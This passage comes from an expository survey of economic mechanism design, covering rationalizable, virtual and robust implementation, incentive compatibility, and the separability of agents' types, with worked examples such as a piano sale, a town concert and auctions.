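The main example in *Rationalizable Incentives* allows any number of outcomes from four upwards. With four, the following utilities fit it:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, both states | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 2, state 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent 2, state 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Agent 2 knows the state. Agent 1 does not, and assigns probability q to state 1. All four outcomes are acceptable in state 1, but only c and d are acceptable in state 2. H therefore contains eight functions, and only three satisfy Bayesian incentive compatibility: always c, always d, and b in state 1 with c in state 2. If the planner wanted a in state 1 and d in state 2, for example, agent 2 would always report state 2. With K outcomes, H contains 2K functions, and still only three satisfy the condition. Setwise incentive compatibility holds because "always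 d" is at least as good for both agents as any outcome a lie could produce.

In the mechanism, agent 1 picks a row and agent 2 a column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | b | c | c |
| 2 | b | a | a | c | c |
| 3 | a | b | a | c | c |
| 4 | c | c | c | d | c |
| 5 | a | a | b | c | d |

- **Agent 2 in state 2** does better with column 4 than with columns 1 to 3 in every row. Column 4 is a best reply to row 4, and column 5 to row 5.
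- **Agent 2 in state 1** can justify every column. Columns 1, 2 and 3 give b against rows 2, 3 and 1, and columns 4 and 5 give d against rows 4 and 5.
- **Agent 1** can justify any row by expecting agent 2 to choose the column with the same number in state 1 and column 4 in state 2. Against this belief, row 1 gives 2q and row 4 gives 3(1 − q), so q must be at least 0.6.

Row 5 then makes all four outcomes possible in state 1, while columns 4 and 5 contain only c and d, as the rule requires in state 2. If q is below 0.6, further deletion removes the first three rows and then the first three columns. Outcomes a and b can no longer occur, so the mechanism implements the rule only weakly.

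A planner who wants only weak implementation does not need this table, since d is everyone's favourite and acceptable in both states. The violations of incentive compatibility matter here only because the planner requires that a and b remain possible.

### Selling the piano

No such shortcut exists for the sale of the piano. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and the ranges of possible values overlap, no efficient function that leaves neither of them worse off is Bayesian incentive compatible. Kunimoto and colleagues reconsider this problem with finitely many possible values.

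Suppose the price always equals the owner's reported value. The neighbour's report then affects only whether the sale happens, so the neighbour has no reason to lie, but the owner would exaggerate. If the price instead equals the neighbour's reported value, the owner would be honest and the neighbour would understate. Under each function, the trader who receives the whole gain has an incentive to report honestly. Both functions are in H, so setwise incentive compatibility holds.

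In the mechanism, each trader reports a value, proposes a function from H and names a number from 0 to 1. If the proposals agree, the planner applies them to the reported values. Otherwise the proposal with the highest number below 1 wins, and a fixed function applies if there is no single winner. Whatever a trader believes, naming a number close enough to 1 makes the trader's favourite terms almost certain to win. Honesty is best under those terms, so lying is never a best reply. Any proposal can accompany an honest report, because each trader may expect the other to name a higher number and propose generous terms. Whoever wins, the neighbour gets the piano for between 20 and 80.

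This argument requires honesty to be strictly better than lying, but under these prices a buyer may lose nothing by telling a small lie. Kunimoto and colleagues therefore run a side lottery instead of the sale with a small probability ε. Values are measured in hundreds here, so they lie between 0 and 1. In one version, a buyer who reports r gets the piano with probability r and pays r²/2 either way. A buyer with value v expects vr − r²/2, which is highest at r = v. Because ε can be as small as the planner likes but must be positive, the mechanism can get arbitrarily close to efficiency without reaching it.

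The general condition is *setwise dominance*. For each agent there must be a function f_i in H such that

u_i(f_i(t_i, t′_{−i}), t) ≥ u_i(f′(t′_i, t′_{−i}), t)

for every f′ in H, whatever the others' true types t_{−i} and reports t′_{−i}, with a strict inequality if t′_i differs from t_i. This is sufficient for any number of agents. It is not necessary: Kunimoto and colleagues say that their main example satisfies it, but "always d" gives agent 2 the same outcome after a lie as after the truth, so the strict part fails there. The five-by-five table works nonetheless.

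In the piano mechanism, a trader has a best reply to any definite plan of the other trader, but not to every belief about it. If the other's number could be arbitrarily close to 1, a higher number would always be better, yet 1 itself does not count. To guarantee a best reply to every belief, Kunimoto and colleagues require that f_i does not depend on the others' types. F must also contain all mixtures of its outcomes, unless the mechanism adds a second stage in which a randomly chosen agent decides. To get this guarantee for the piano, the planner must also accept a sale at price 0 and one at the highest possible price, even when the owner values the piano more.

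### When incentive compatibility is still necessary

Rationalizability is one of several theories that do not assume agents have correct expectations. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, studies under which of these theories Bayesian incentive compatibility remains necessary. For functions, it remains necessary under theories that satisfy *weak solution consistency*: for each type, the mechanism has some solution in which that type would not gain by sending the message of another type of the same agent. This solution may differ across types, but when the planner implements a function, all solutions give the same outcomes, so the conditions for the separate types together imply Bayesian incentive compatibility.

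The property holds for Bayesian equilibrium and, in mechanisms where best replies exist, for interim correlated rationalizability. It also holds for Δ-rationalizability if agents may believe that each type of every other agent sends a single message. The impossibility of efficient trade therefore extends to all of these theories when the planner wants to implement a single function.

In *level-k* models, a level-0 agent follows some fixed habit, a level-1 agent replies to that habit, a level-2 agent replies to level 1, and so on. Suppose that a buyer and a seller, with values between 0 and 1, each name a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. If both are of level 1 and expect the other to name a random price, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 and a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/3. A buyer with value 0.5 then almost never trades and would gain by acting like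 one with value 0.75, so the agents produce a function that violates incentive compatibility. If agents can also be of level 2, the mechanism no longer produces a single function, because the outcome can depend on the buyer's level. For example, when a level-1 seller with value 0.1 asks for 0.4, a level-2 buyer with value 0.5 offers 0.44 and trades, while a level-1 buyer with the same value offers only 0.33 and does not.

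*Cursed equilibrium*, in which agents underestimate how much others' actions depend on those others' information, lacks the property when agents care about one another's types. Suppose that two agents each have type 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that each can enter or stay out for 0. An agent who enters gets their own type, plus three times the other's type if the other stays out. If only type 1 enters, an agent of type 1 gets 1 when the other is also type 1 and −2 otherwise, an average of −0.5, and would do better to copy type −1 and stay out. An agent who ignores the link between the other's type and action expects 1 and enters. A planner can implement such a function because the agents do not notice that they would gain by lying.

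Weak solution consistency implies much less for sets of functions. Each type needs only one function in the set under which it would report honestly, and that function may differ between types. Rubbini shows that all functions in the set must satisfy Bayesian incentive compatibility only if no type would gain by copying another in any solution. This condition comes close to assuming equilibrium.

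Some goals still cannot be achieved. If every function in the set makes the winner of an auction pay the full value of the object, a bidder who reports truthfully always earns nothing. A bidder with a high value would then rather imitate a lower type that sometimes wins, and no other function in the set can remove this incentive.

### Who chooses among the acceptable outcomes

A planner who implements a set of outcomes cannot predict which one will occur. Rubbini describes a trade-off in which a unique outcome gives more precise predictions but brings back the strict incentive conditions. Kunimoto and colleagues reply that a planner should not prefer one acceptable outcome to another, so using different outcomes to provide incentives does not make the planner worse off.

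The reply is sound if the set contains everything the planner is indifferent about, but efficiency alone is a weak standard. Kunimoto and colleagues also approximate the set of all efficient divisions of a stock of goods, and their construction relies on divisions that give almost everything to one person. In the piano example, the neighbour may gain 60 or nothing. Each trader could get their favourite terms if they knew the other's message, so no pair of messages satisfies both, and at least one trader is wrong about who will set the price.

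The planner also cannot simply narrow the set. Suppose only prices in the middle half of the range are acceptable, which here means 35 to 65. The lowest acceptable price then depends on the neighbour's own report. A neighbour who is sure that the owner's value is 20 can lower that price from 35 to 30 by claiming a value of 60 instead of 80, so setwise incentive compatibility fails.

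## Types that no mechanism can separate

A planner who wants a particular outcome in each state can also tolerate a small chance of a different one. A rule is *virtually implementable* if, for every ε > 0, there is a mechanism in which every type has a rationalizable message and all rationalizable messages lead to the prescribed outcome with probability at least 1 − ε.

This tolerance lets the planner learn more. When it rains, a mechanism that implements the aunt's rule exactly cannot show her whether the film is good. If she accepts a 1% chance of another outing, she can let Carla choose between the museum and the cinema in that 1% of cases, and Carla's choice shows whether the film is good. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) uses this freedom to virtually implement almost any rule when three or more agents know the state.

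Tolerance helps less with incentives. Suppose utilities are between 0 and 1, and some type would gain 0.1 by lying under the rule f. Replacing f with a close approximation changes the type's payoffs from honesty and from lying by at most ε each, so the type still gains by lying if ε is below 0.05. Bayesian incentive compatibility therefore remains necessary. Ties do less harm than under exact implementation, because the planner can often break them with a small reward for honesty. For example, a tie rules out exact rationalizable implementation of Palfrey's rule, but a planner who can impose small fines can implement it virtually.

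### Splitting types round by round

When agents know only part of the state, some types may behave alike in every mechanism. Abreu and Matsushima found a procedure for identifying them, in a companion manuscript on incomplete information. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, describe it as follows:

1. Put all the types of each agent in one group.
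2. Split the types that rank fixed lotteries differently. A fixed lottery is the same whatever anyone's type, and each type evaluates it with its interim beliefs.
3. Split the types that rank *plans* differently, where a plan can assign a different lottery to each combination of the other agents' groups.
4. Repeat step 3 with the new groups until nothing changes.

A rule is *measurable* if replacing a type with another from the same final group never changes the outcome.

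For example, a town can hold a concert by Alice, with Bob as the only listener, or leave the hall dark, which is worth 0 to both. Alice has rehearsed either jazz or folk, and Bob likes only one of the two. The four combinations are equally likely. The concert is worth the following:

| | Alice has rehearsed jazz | Alice has rehearsed folk |
|---|---|---|
| To Alice | 1 | −1 |
| To Bob, if he likes jazz | 2 | 0 |
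| To Bob, if he likes folk | 0 | 2 |

In the first round, Alice's types split because she wants to perform only if she has rehearsed jazz. Bob's types do not split, since a concert is worth 1 on average to either type. In the second round, the planner can offer Bob plans that depend on Alice's group. A plan to hold the concert only if Alice has rehearsed jazz is worth 1 to Bob if he likes jazz and 0 if he likes folk, and the opposite plan reverses these values. Bob's types therefore split too, and every rule is measurable.

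Suppose the town wants a concert exactly when Bob likes the music. If Alice reports honestly, Bob strictly prefers to do the same. Alice is indifferent between her reports, because half of the possible listeners like each kind of music. The rule depends on her report, so her indifference rules out exact implementation in rationalizable messages, but virtual implementation is still possible.

### A mechanism for the concert

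The following mechanism adapts the method of Abreu and Matsushima to this example. Each agent states their type once and then again on 10,000 numbered forms. A unit of money is worth one unit of utility.

- With probability 1%, Alice's first statement decides alone. The concert takes place if she says jazz.
- With probability 0.1%, the concert takes place if the two first statements match.
- Otherwise, the planner picks a form at random and applies the rule to what both agents wrote on it.
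- An agent who contradicts their own first statement pays a fine of 0.0005, unless the other agent did so on an earlier form.

Alice gains 0.01 from an honest first statement through the 1% clause. By making it, she can lose at most 0.001 through the second clause and 0.0005 in fines, so the first round of deletion removes her false first statements. Bob then gains 0.001 from an honest first statement, which is more than the fine, so the second round removes his false first statements.

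Deletion then removes the lies on the forms one form at a time, because a lie on a single form can bring in at most 0.0004, which is less than the fine. Only honest messages remain, and the town gets what it wants with probability at least 98.9%.

The weights have to decline in this way because, if the second clause had the same probability as the first, Alice might misstate her programme to influence the outcome of Bob's clause. The mechanism also takes about ten thousand rounds of deletion. *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) identifies conditions on types under which two rounds are enough and the number of messages does not grow with the precision.

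### Why the remaining groups share a message

Now suppose that Alice enjoys performing either programme, so the concert is always worth 1 to her. Neither agent's types split in the first round, and the procedure stops at once. The town's rule is still incentive compatible, but no finite mechanism comes close to implementing it:

1. Suppose Bob expects Alice to send the same message whatever she has rehearsed. Each of his replies then leads to a fixed lottery. Both of his types rank fixed lotteries in the same way, so they have a best reply in common.
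2. Alice's two types likewise have a common best reply to any message that Bob sends regardless of his taste.
3. Each agent therefore still has a message common to both types after every round of deletion. A finite mechanism has only finitely many rounds, so such a message is rationalizable.
4. When both agents send these messages, the town gets the same lottery in all four states.

The same reasoning shows that measurability is necessary in general. Abreu and Matsushima proved that measurability and Bayesian incentive compatibility are together sufficient if every type cares about some choice between outcomes and the planner can reward or punish each agent separately.

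The last requirement matters if, for example, the aunt wants the children to visit the museum in the sun and the park in the rain. All three know the weather, so she can detect a lie by any one of them. But in sunny weather, they could all send the messages meant for rain and get the park, which is worth 2 to each of them instead of 0. Since the children have identical utilities, the messages that are jointly best for them form an equilibrium and are therefore rationalizable. These messages give each child at least 2, so the aunt cannot carry out her plan. Artemov and colleagues claim in their 2007 draft to do without separate rewards, but this example contradicts the claim.

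### How often types stay together

*Some Limitations of Virtual Bayesian Implementation* (Serrano and Vohra, 2001) gives an example in which a planner can virtually implement only constant rules, which prescribe the same outcome in every state. Their later paper examines how typical such cases are.

One of the paper's examples, from Palfrey and Srivastava, can be told as a story about three villagers choosing between two sites for a well, a and b. Each villager has a hint that points to one site. The hints are independent, and each points to b with probability 0.8. The better site is the one that most hints point to. Every villager gets 1 from the better site and 0 from the other.

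A villager with a hint for a believes that b is better with probability 0.64, since this requires both of the other hints to favour b. A villager with a hint for b puts the probability at 0.96. Both therefore prefer b, and with only two outcomes, everyone who prefers b ranks all lotteries in the same way, by the probability of b. The types cannot be separated, so only constant rules are measurable, even though everyone would want the village to follow the majority of the hints.

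The types separate in the first round if the village has a third outcome, digging no well, which is worth 0. A villager with a hint for a then prefers site a, worth 0.36, to a coin toss between b and no well, worth 0.32. A villager with a hint for b prefers the coin toss, worth 0.48, to site a, worth 0.04.

Serrano and Vohra's *type diversity* condition requires that no two types of an agent have the same preferences over fixed lotteries. When it holds, every rule is measurable. With at least three outcomes, it holds for almost all utilities, and a small change to the utilities can restore it. With two outcomes, it must fail for any agent with more than two types.

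In the village, though, Abreu and Matsushima's theorem does not apply even with a third outcome, because the villagers have identical preferences. Small individual payments would solve this problem and remove the need for a third outcome. Each villager values b more than a, by 0.28 or 0.92 depending on their hint, so a price between these amounts separates the types.

Weaker conditions suffice when the planner relies on equilibrium. Serrano and Vohra prove that a planner can virtually implement a rule in pure Bayesian equilibrium exactly when the rule is incentive compatible and satisfies *virtual monotonicity*. Virtual monotonicity is weaker than Bayesian monotonicity because the whistle-blower's preference reversal may involve another incentive compatible rule instead of f. In the village, every rule satisfies virtual monotonicity, even with two outcomes. But the mechanism includes an integer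 game, so the result does not carry over to finite mechanisms.

Duggan (1997) likewise found in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation* that incentive compatibility is almost sufficient in equilibrium. The paper also contains an example of a rule that a planner can implement exactly in equilibrium but not even virtually by iterated deletion.

The claim that inseparable types are rare depends on which utilities count as typical. Economic models often use utilities whose structure makes coincidences common. For example, agents may have the same tastes and differ only in what they know about a shared risk, as in some insurance problems.

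### When the planner knows nothing about beliefs

All these results assume that the planner knows each type's beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, drop this assumption. Their planner knows only which *payoff types* (private information that affects preferences) are possible and how utilities depend on them. As under belief-free rationalizability, agents may hold any beliefs about one another.

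Two payoff types are *strategically indistinguishable* if every finite mechanism has a message that is rationalizable for both, possibly under different beliefs. Bergemann and Morris find these pairs with a procedure like the one above, but it deletes sets of types instead of splitting groups. A set of agent i's types is *separated* by given sets of the others' types if no single preference over lotteries is possible for every type in i's set when i is certain that the others' types are in the given sets. The procedure starts with all sets of each agent's types and repeatedly deletes any set that is separated by every remaining combination of the others' sets, until no more can be deleted. Two types are indistinguishable exactly when the set containing just those two survives.

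For example, three bidders compete for an object. Each has a signal between 0 and 1 and values the object at that signal plus g times the sum of the other two signals. Bidders evaluate money linearly, so their preferences depend only on the object's expected value.

Suppose g is 0.4. A bidder with signal 0 can have any expected value from 0 to 0.8, depending on beliefs, and a bidder with signal 1 can have any expected value from 1 to 1.8. These ranges do not overlap, so the planner can tell the two signals apart. Two signals can lead to the same expected value only if they are at most 0.8 apart.

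In the next round, the others' signals lie in sets no wider than 0.8, so a bidder's value can vary by at most 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.64, and the procedure deletes every set wider than that. The limit keeps falling by a fifth each round, to 0.51, then 0.41, and is below 0.01 after 21 rounds. The procedure therefore eventually separates any two different signals.

Now suppose g is 0.6. A bidder with signal 0 can have any value from 0 to 1.2, and a bidder with signal 1 can have any value from 1 to 2.2. Both can value the object at 1.1 if the first expects the other signals to add up to about 1.83 and the second expects them to add up to about 0.17. A bidder with any signal in between can also value it at 1.1. The procedure therefore deletes nothing, and all signals share a rationalizable message in every finite mechanism.

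These beliefs are odd but not contradictory. The bidder with signal 0 expects the others to have signals of about 0.92 on average. To explain why they would act as if the object were worth 1.1, the bidder must suppose that the others expect signals of only about 0.15. Bidders who shared a common prior could not all hold such beliefs, but the planner's assumptions do not rule these beliefs out.

With I bidders, each round multiplies the width limit by g(I − 1), so signals separate if and only if g is below 1/(I − 1). This threshold is 0.5 for three bidders and about 0.11 for ten.

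Bergemann and Morris prove that two conditions are necessary for virtual implementation without assumptions about beliefs, and that they are also sufficient if the planner can reward agents separately. First, the rule must treat indistinguishable types alike. Second, it must satisfy *ex post incentive compatibility*, meaning that reporting honestly is a best reply for each agent whatever the others' types are, as long as the others report honestly.

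A planner who wants to give the object to the bidder who values it most can satisfy the second condition whenever g is at most 1. The bidder with the highest signal gets the object and pays what it would be worth to them if their signal equalled the second highest. If g is 0.4 and the signals are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the winner values the object at 1.22 and pays 0.82. For g between 0.5 and 1, honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of this auction, but no finite mechanism can exclude bad outcomes. If it were common knowledge that signals are independent and uniform, each bidder's expected value would be their signal plus g, and all signals would separate in the first round, whatever g is.

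### When the planner has a list of possible beliefs

Artemov and colleagues (2013) reach a much more permissive conclusion. They assume that each agent's *first-order belief*, the belief about the others' payoff types, comes from a finite list that is common knowledge, and they leave all higher-order beliefs unrestricted. This is Δ-rationalizability with the listed beliefs as the restriction. They argue that the assumption is mild because people can usually state simple probabilities, for example when they buy insurance.

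A *pseudo-type* is a payoff type combined with a first-order belief. With at least three outcomes, almost all environments satisfy type diversity for pseudo-types. In those environments, a planner who can reward agents separately can virtually implement any rule that gives every listed pseudo-type a reason to report honestly.

Suppose again that g is 0.6, that the possible signals are 0, 0.5 and 1, and that each bidder expects the other two signals to add up to either 0.2 or 1.8. The six pseudo-types have these values:

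| Signal | Expects a sum of 0.2 | Expects a sum of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.08 |

All six values differ, so the first round separates every pseudo-type, even though g is above the threshold. But the planner must distinguish a value of 1.08 from one of 1.12. If the expected sums could be off by 0.034 in either direction, bidders with signals 0 and 1 could have the same value, and the first round would no longer separate them.

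The two papers differ over whether such coincidences matter. Kunimoto and colleagues trace the disagreement to two papers by Serrano and Vohra. The first shows what happens when types share the same preferences, and the second shows how rare this is. Bergemann and Morris reply that it is rare only because the planner knows so much about beliefs. If signals can take any value from 0 to 1, type diversity requires the planner to know each bidder's belief exactly.

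They also consider an intermediate case, in which each belief puts a weight of at least 1 − δ on the uniform distribution and is otherwise unrestricted. The condition for separation is then gδ < 1/(I − 1), which with three bidders and g = 0.6 means that δ must be below 5/6. So the planner needs to know only that slightly more than a sixth of every bidder's belief is uniform.

Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), in *Evaluating the Conditions for Robust Mechanism Design*, argue that indistinguishable types are rare even without a finite list. They consider environments where the others' types affect an agent's payoff types differently, which excludes the linear auction. They claim that in these environments, for an open and dense set of beliefs (roughly, almost all beliefs), no two payoff types have the same preferences over fixed lotteries.

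The claim fails in a simple case with three outcomes. Suppose the best outcome is always worth 1 to an agent and the worst 0. The middle outcome is worth 0.2 or 0.8 to the agent's first payoff type and 0.3 or 0.8 to the second, depending on another agent's type. As beliefs vary, its expected value ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 for the first type and from 0.3 to 0.8 for the second. An open and dense set of beliefs gives each type an open and dense set of values in its range, and two such sets always overlap between 0.3 and 0.8.

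Their result about incentives does hold. If an agent gains by lying when the others have a particular combination of types, the agent also gains by lying when nearly certain of that combination. Any open and dense set of beliefs includes such near-certain beliefs, so incentive compatibility for all beliefs in the set is the same as ex post incentive compatibility. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that, generically, only constant rules satisfy this condition. The 2006 result does not apply to the auction because each bidder's private information is a single number.

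## When the planner does not know what the agents know

Bergemann and Morris's planner made no assumptions about the agents' beliefs but accepted a small chance of the wrong outcome. A planner who wants the right outcome every time usually has to know the agents' types, which include their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. In practice, nobody can check more than the first few levels.

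### One e-mail exchange with two opposite results

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) uses a version of Rubinstein's e-mail game in which the unchecked layers of belief can lead the agents to either action.

Suppose a baker and a café owner each decide whether to open on a public holiday. If both open, enough people come into town for each to earn θ. A shop that opens alone earns θ − 1, and a closed shop earns 0. If it is common knowledge that θ is 2/5, each shop wants to open only if the other opens with probability at least 3/5. Each shop would open if it expected the other to open and stay closed if it expected the other to stay closed, so both actions are rationalizable.

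Now suppose θ is 2/5 or −2/5 with equal probability, and only the baker learns which. If θ is 2/5, the two computers exchange e-mails as in Rubinstein's game, starting with the baker's, and each message gets lost with probability 1/2.

The earlier argument applies again. At −2/5, opening always loses money, so the baker stays closed. A café owner who has received no message gives this case probability 2/3, because its probability before any messages is 1/2 and the probability that a first message was sent and lost is 1/4. The café owner therefore stays closed too. A sender who gets no reply always gives probability 2/3 to the message having been lost and 1/3 to the reply having been lost. Staying closed is therefore the only rationalizable action, however many messages arrive.

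If the other possible value is 6/5 instead of −2/5, the same exchange has the opposite result, and both shops always open. At 6/5 the baker gains by opening even alone. A café owner who has received nothing gives this case probability 2/3 and expects at least 0.6 from opening. A baker who has received no reply then expects at least (2/3)(0.4) − (1/3)(0.6), or about 0.07, and opens too. The argument continues in the same way for the remaining cases.

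After fifty messages, the shopkeepers know in both versions that θ is 2/5, and each knows that the other knows it, through the same number of layers. Their behaviour depends on which alternative they both know to be false. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination also fails when messages are timed more realistically and when there are more than two players who never all meet at once.

### The structure theorem

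An agent's *first-order* belief is about θ, its *second-order* belief is about θ and the others' first-order beliefs, and so on. Weinstein and Yildiz call two types close if their beliefs nearly agree at every order up to some large k, however much they differ above k. More precisely, a sequence of types converges to a type if, at each order separately, the beliefs converge to that type's beliefs.

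Weinstein and Yildiz assume that there are finitely many actions and that each is strictly the best choice, whatever the others do, for some possible value of θ. They call this assumption *richness*. They prove that if an action a is rationalizable for a type from a finite model, then there are types arbitrarily close to that type for which a is the only rationalizable action. This remains true after any sufficiently small further change in those types' beliefs.

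The proof builds such types one layer at a time. To find a type that must open although it is certain that θ is 2/5:

1. Start with a café owner who is certain that θ is 6/5 and therefore opens.
2. Take a baker who is certain that θ is 2/5 and that the café owner is the type in step 1. The baker expects the café to open, and so opens.
3. Take a café owner who is certain that θ is 2/5 and that the baker is the type in step 2. This café owner opens too.

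Each step adds one more order at which beliefs agree with common knowledge that θ is 2/5. If the first type is a café owner who is certain that θ is −2/5, the steps produce types whose only rationalizable action is to stay closed. In general, a rationalizable action is a best reply to some belief about the others' actions. The proof replaces each action in that belief with a type for whom it is the only rationalizable action, and breaks ties by putting a small probability on values of θ that favour the desired action.

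The theorem limits what a more precise theory of play can predict. Suppose a theory selects the equilibrium in which both shops open, because both earn more there. A researcher who has checked only the first fifty orders of beliefs still cannot rule out a nearby type that must stay closed. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is robust in this sense only if it holds for every rationalizable action.

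The changes in beliefs can be ordinary. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that if each shopkeeper sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, each opens when the estimate is above 1/2 and stays closed when it is below. Both therefore stay closed when θ is 2/5. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later added a forecast that both shopkeepers can see. A sufficiently optimistic forecast can make both shops open at 2/5, even if the private estimates are much more accurate.

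### Mechanisms that need agents to be certain

The richness assumption often fails in mechanisms. Agents care about messages only because of the outcomes they produce, so there may be no state in which Alice would want to report "state 2" whatever Bob reported. Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, therefore keep the possible preferences fixed and change only what the agents know about the state.

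They study *undominated* Nash equilibrium, in which nobody sends a message if another message is never worse for them and sometimes better. With complete information, this theory lets a planner implement almost any rule, including many that violate Maskin monotonicity. One of their examples has two agents with the following rankings, best first:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | c, a, b | c, a, b |
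| Agent 2 | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| The rule | a | c |

Agent 1 picks a row and agent 2 a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | a |
| Bottom | b | c |

In state 1, the only equilibrium is Top with Left, which gives a. In state 2 there are two equilibria, Top with Left and Bottom with Right. But agent 2 now prefers c to b, so Right is never worse than Left and is better against Bottom. Only Bottom with Right is undominated, and it gives c, as the rule requires.

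Suppose that agent 1 always knows the state, but in state 1 agent 2 receives the signal for state 2 with small probability ε. After that signal, agent 2 is almost certain that the state is 2, but Left is no longer dominated. If agent 1 chose Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, Left would do strictly better, because it would give b instead of c when the state is 1. So always playing Top and Left is an undominated equilibrium for every positive ε, and the planner gets a in state 2.

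Chung and Ely prove that any mechanism for a rule that violates Maskin monotonicity has this weakness, provided agents are indifferent between two outcomes only when the outcomes differ in ways that never affect them. The proof requires that some agents be slightly unsure of their own preferences, as agent 2 is here about b and c. If agents always know their own preferences, Left remains dominated, and Chung and Ely find that robustness is much less of a concern. Such uncertainty is realistic in contracts, where the value of something can depend on what the other party did earlier.

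John Moore and Rafael Repullo's mechanisms from 1988 use several stages instead. In a simplified version, a machine is worth 14 or 10 to a buyer, and the price should equal this value:

1. The buyer states the value. A buyer who says 14 gets the machine for 14.
2. If the buyer says 10, the seller can accept and sell for 10, or challenge the claim.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the machine for 13. If the buyer does, the seller receives the fine as well as the price. If not, there is no sale and the seller pays a fine of 9 too.

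This works if the buyer and seller both know the machine's value. The buyer accepts the offer of 13 only if the machine is worth 14, so the seller challenges false claims but not true ones, and the buyer tells the truth.

Suppose instead that when the value is 10, the buyer mistakes it for 14 with a small probability ε, while the seller always knows the value. There is now an equilibrium in which the buyer always says 10 and the seller never challenges. A buyer who believed the value was 14 and then faced a challenge would conclude that the seller knew it was 10, and would refuse to pay 13. A challenge would therefore cost the seller 9, whereas accepting would earn 10. Because the seller's payoffs do not depend on the machine's value, the buyer has no better reason to attribute the challenge to a seller who knows the value is 14. The planner gets the wrong price whenever the machine is worth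 14, however small ε is.

Honesty can also break down. Suppose both values are equally likely and each party independently misjudges the value with the same small probability. If buyers were honest, a seller who saw 14 and heard 10 would conclude that the buyer saw 10. Even after learning what the seller saw, this buyer would value the machine at only 12 on average and refuse to pay 13. The seller would therefore not challenge the claim, so a buyer who saw 14 could safely claim 10.

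Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that small perturbations of this kind create bad equilibria in such mechanisms whenever the rule violates Maskin monotonicity. The price rule violates it, because no alternative moves above "the machine for 10" in either party's ranking when the machine's value rises to 14. Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in a paper also called *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, likewise find that only monotonic rules survive such perturbations when the planner relies on subgame-perfect equilibrium, the theory behind multi-stage mechanisms. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* concludes that Nash implementation is the right standard for a planner who insists on robustness to these perturbations. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, by contrast, design a mechanism for Nash equilibrium that uses arbitrarily small transfers and remains reliable under the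 perturbations.

### How caution leads to rationalizability

Jain, Korpela and Lombardi (2022), in *An Iterative Approach to Rationalizable Implementation*, identify two assumptions behind equilibrium implementation: each agent correctly predicts what the others will do, and the agents' possible types and beliefs are common knowledge. A planner who doubts only the second assumption may still have to give up the first.

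Oury and Tercieux's *continuous implementation* requires only that one equilibrium give the right outcome for the types in the planner's model, but its outcome must also approach the right one as other types approach those in the model. The blackout mechanism fails this test. It gives oil only if Alice and Bob both report state 1 and gas only if both report state 2, and the authority wants oil in state 1.

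1. If it is common knowledge that the state is 2, Alice must report 2, because the authority cannot get gas otherwise.
2. Take a type of Bob who is certain that the state is 1 and that Alice is the type in step 1. He expects a report of 2 and matches it, since he prefers even gas to a blackout.
3. Take a type of Alice who is certain that the state is 1 and that Bob is the type in step 2. She reports 2 as well.

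Continuing in this way produces, for any order, types whose beliefs agree with common knowledge of state 1 up to that order but who report 2. When two such types meet in state 1, the authority gets gas. This happens in every equilibrium, because step 1 uses only what the authority requires, and each later type has a single best reply. The chain does not need the richness assumption, since it starts from a type in the planner's model.

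If the planner also cannot rule out that some messages are costly to send, richness does hold, because any message is the best choice when all the others cost enough. The structure theorem then applies to any finite mechanism. If some rationalizable messages lead to the wrong outcome, there are nearby types for which those messages are the only rationalizable ones, and every equilibrium that includes these types gives the wrong outcome for them. So a planner who wants one good equilibrium that still works after small errors about the agents' types has to make sure every rationalizable outcome is correct.

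For finite mechanisms, controlling finitely many orders of beliefs is also enough, a robustness result that goes back to Alfredo Di Tillio (2011). In a finite model, deletion ends after some number K of rounds, and the surviving messages depend only on the first K orders of beliefs. Each deleted message does worse than some alternative by a definite margin against every remaining belief. A type whose first K orders of beliefs are close enough to those of a type in the model therefore has no additional rationalizable messages, so it also produces the right outcome. The argument does not cover mechanisms where deletion needs infinitely many rounds.

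### Implementation for every possible belief

*Robust implementation* goes further and requires the mechanism to work for all beliefs, not just those close to the planner's model. The planner knows which payoff types are possible. A *type space* lists each agent's possible types and gives each type a payoff type and a belief about the other agents' types. The mechanism must have a solution in every type space, and every solution must give the outcome that the rule prescribes for the agents' payoff types.

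The second requirement is the same whether "solution" means equilibrium or rationalizable messages. Suppose that Alice and Bob both know that the state is 1, and that each has two types, "1" and "2". Each type is certain that the other agent's type has the same name, and each reports its own name. This is an equilibrium of the blackout mechanism, because every type correctly predicts what each type of the other agent does. But when Alice's type "2" meets Bob's type "1", the result is a blackout. Equilibrium allows this because it doesn't require agents to be right about which type they are facing. In the same way, any rationalizable message is an equilibrium message in some type space, so a planner who trusts equilibrium but does not know the type space must prevent the same bad outcomes as one who relies only on rationality.

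Kunimoto and Saran (2020), in *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms*, show that the two approaches differ only in the first requirement, that a solution exists. This is easier to satisfy with rationalizable messages. Their condition, *weak robust monotonicity*, resembles weak IRM but cannot use averages over known beliefs. A plan y is now permitted for payoff type k of agent i if, for every combination s of the others' payoff types,

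y(s) = f(k, s) or u_i(f(k, s); k, s) > u_i(y(s); k, s).

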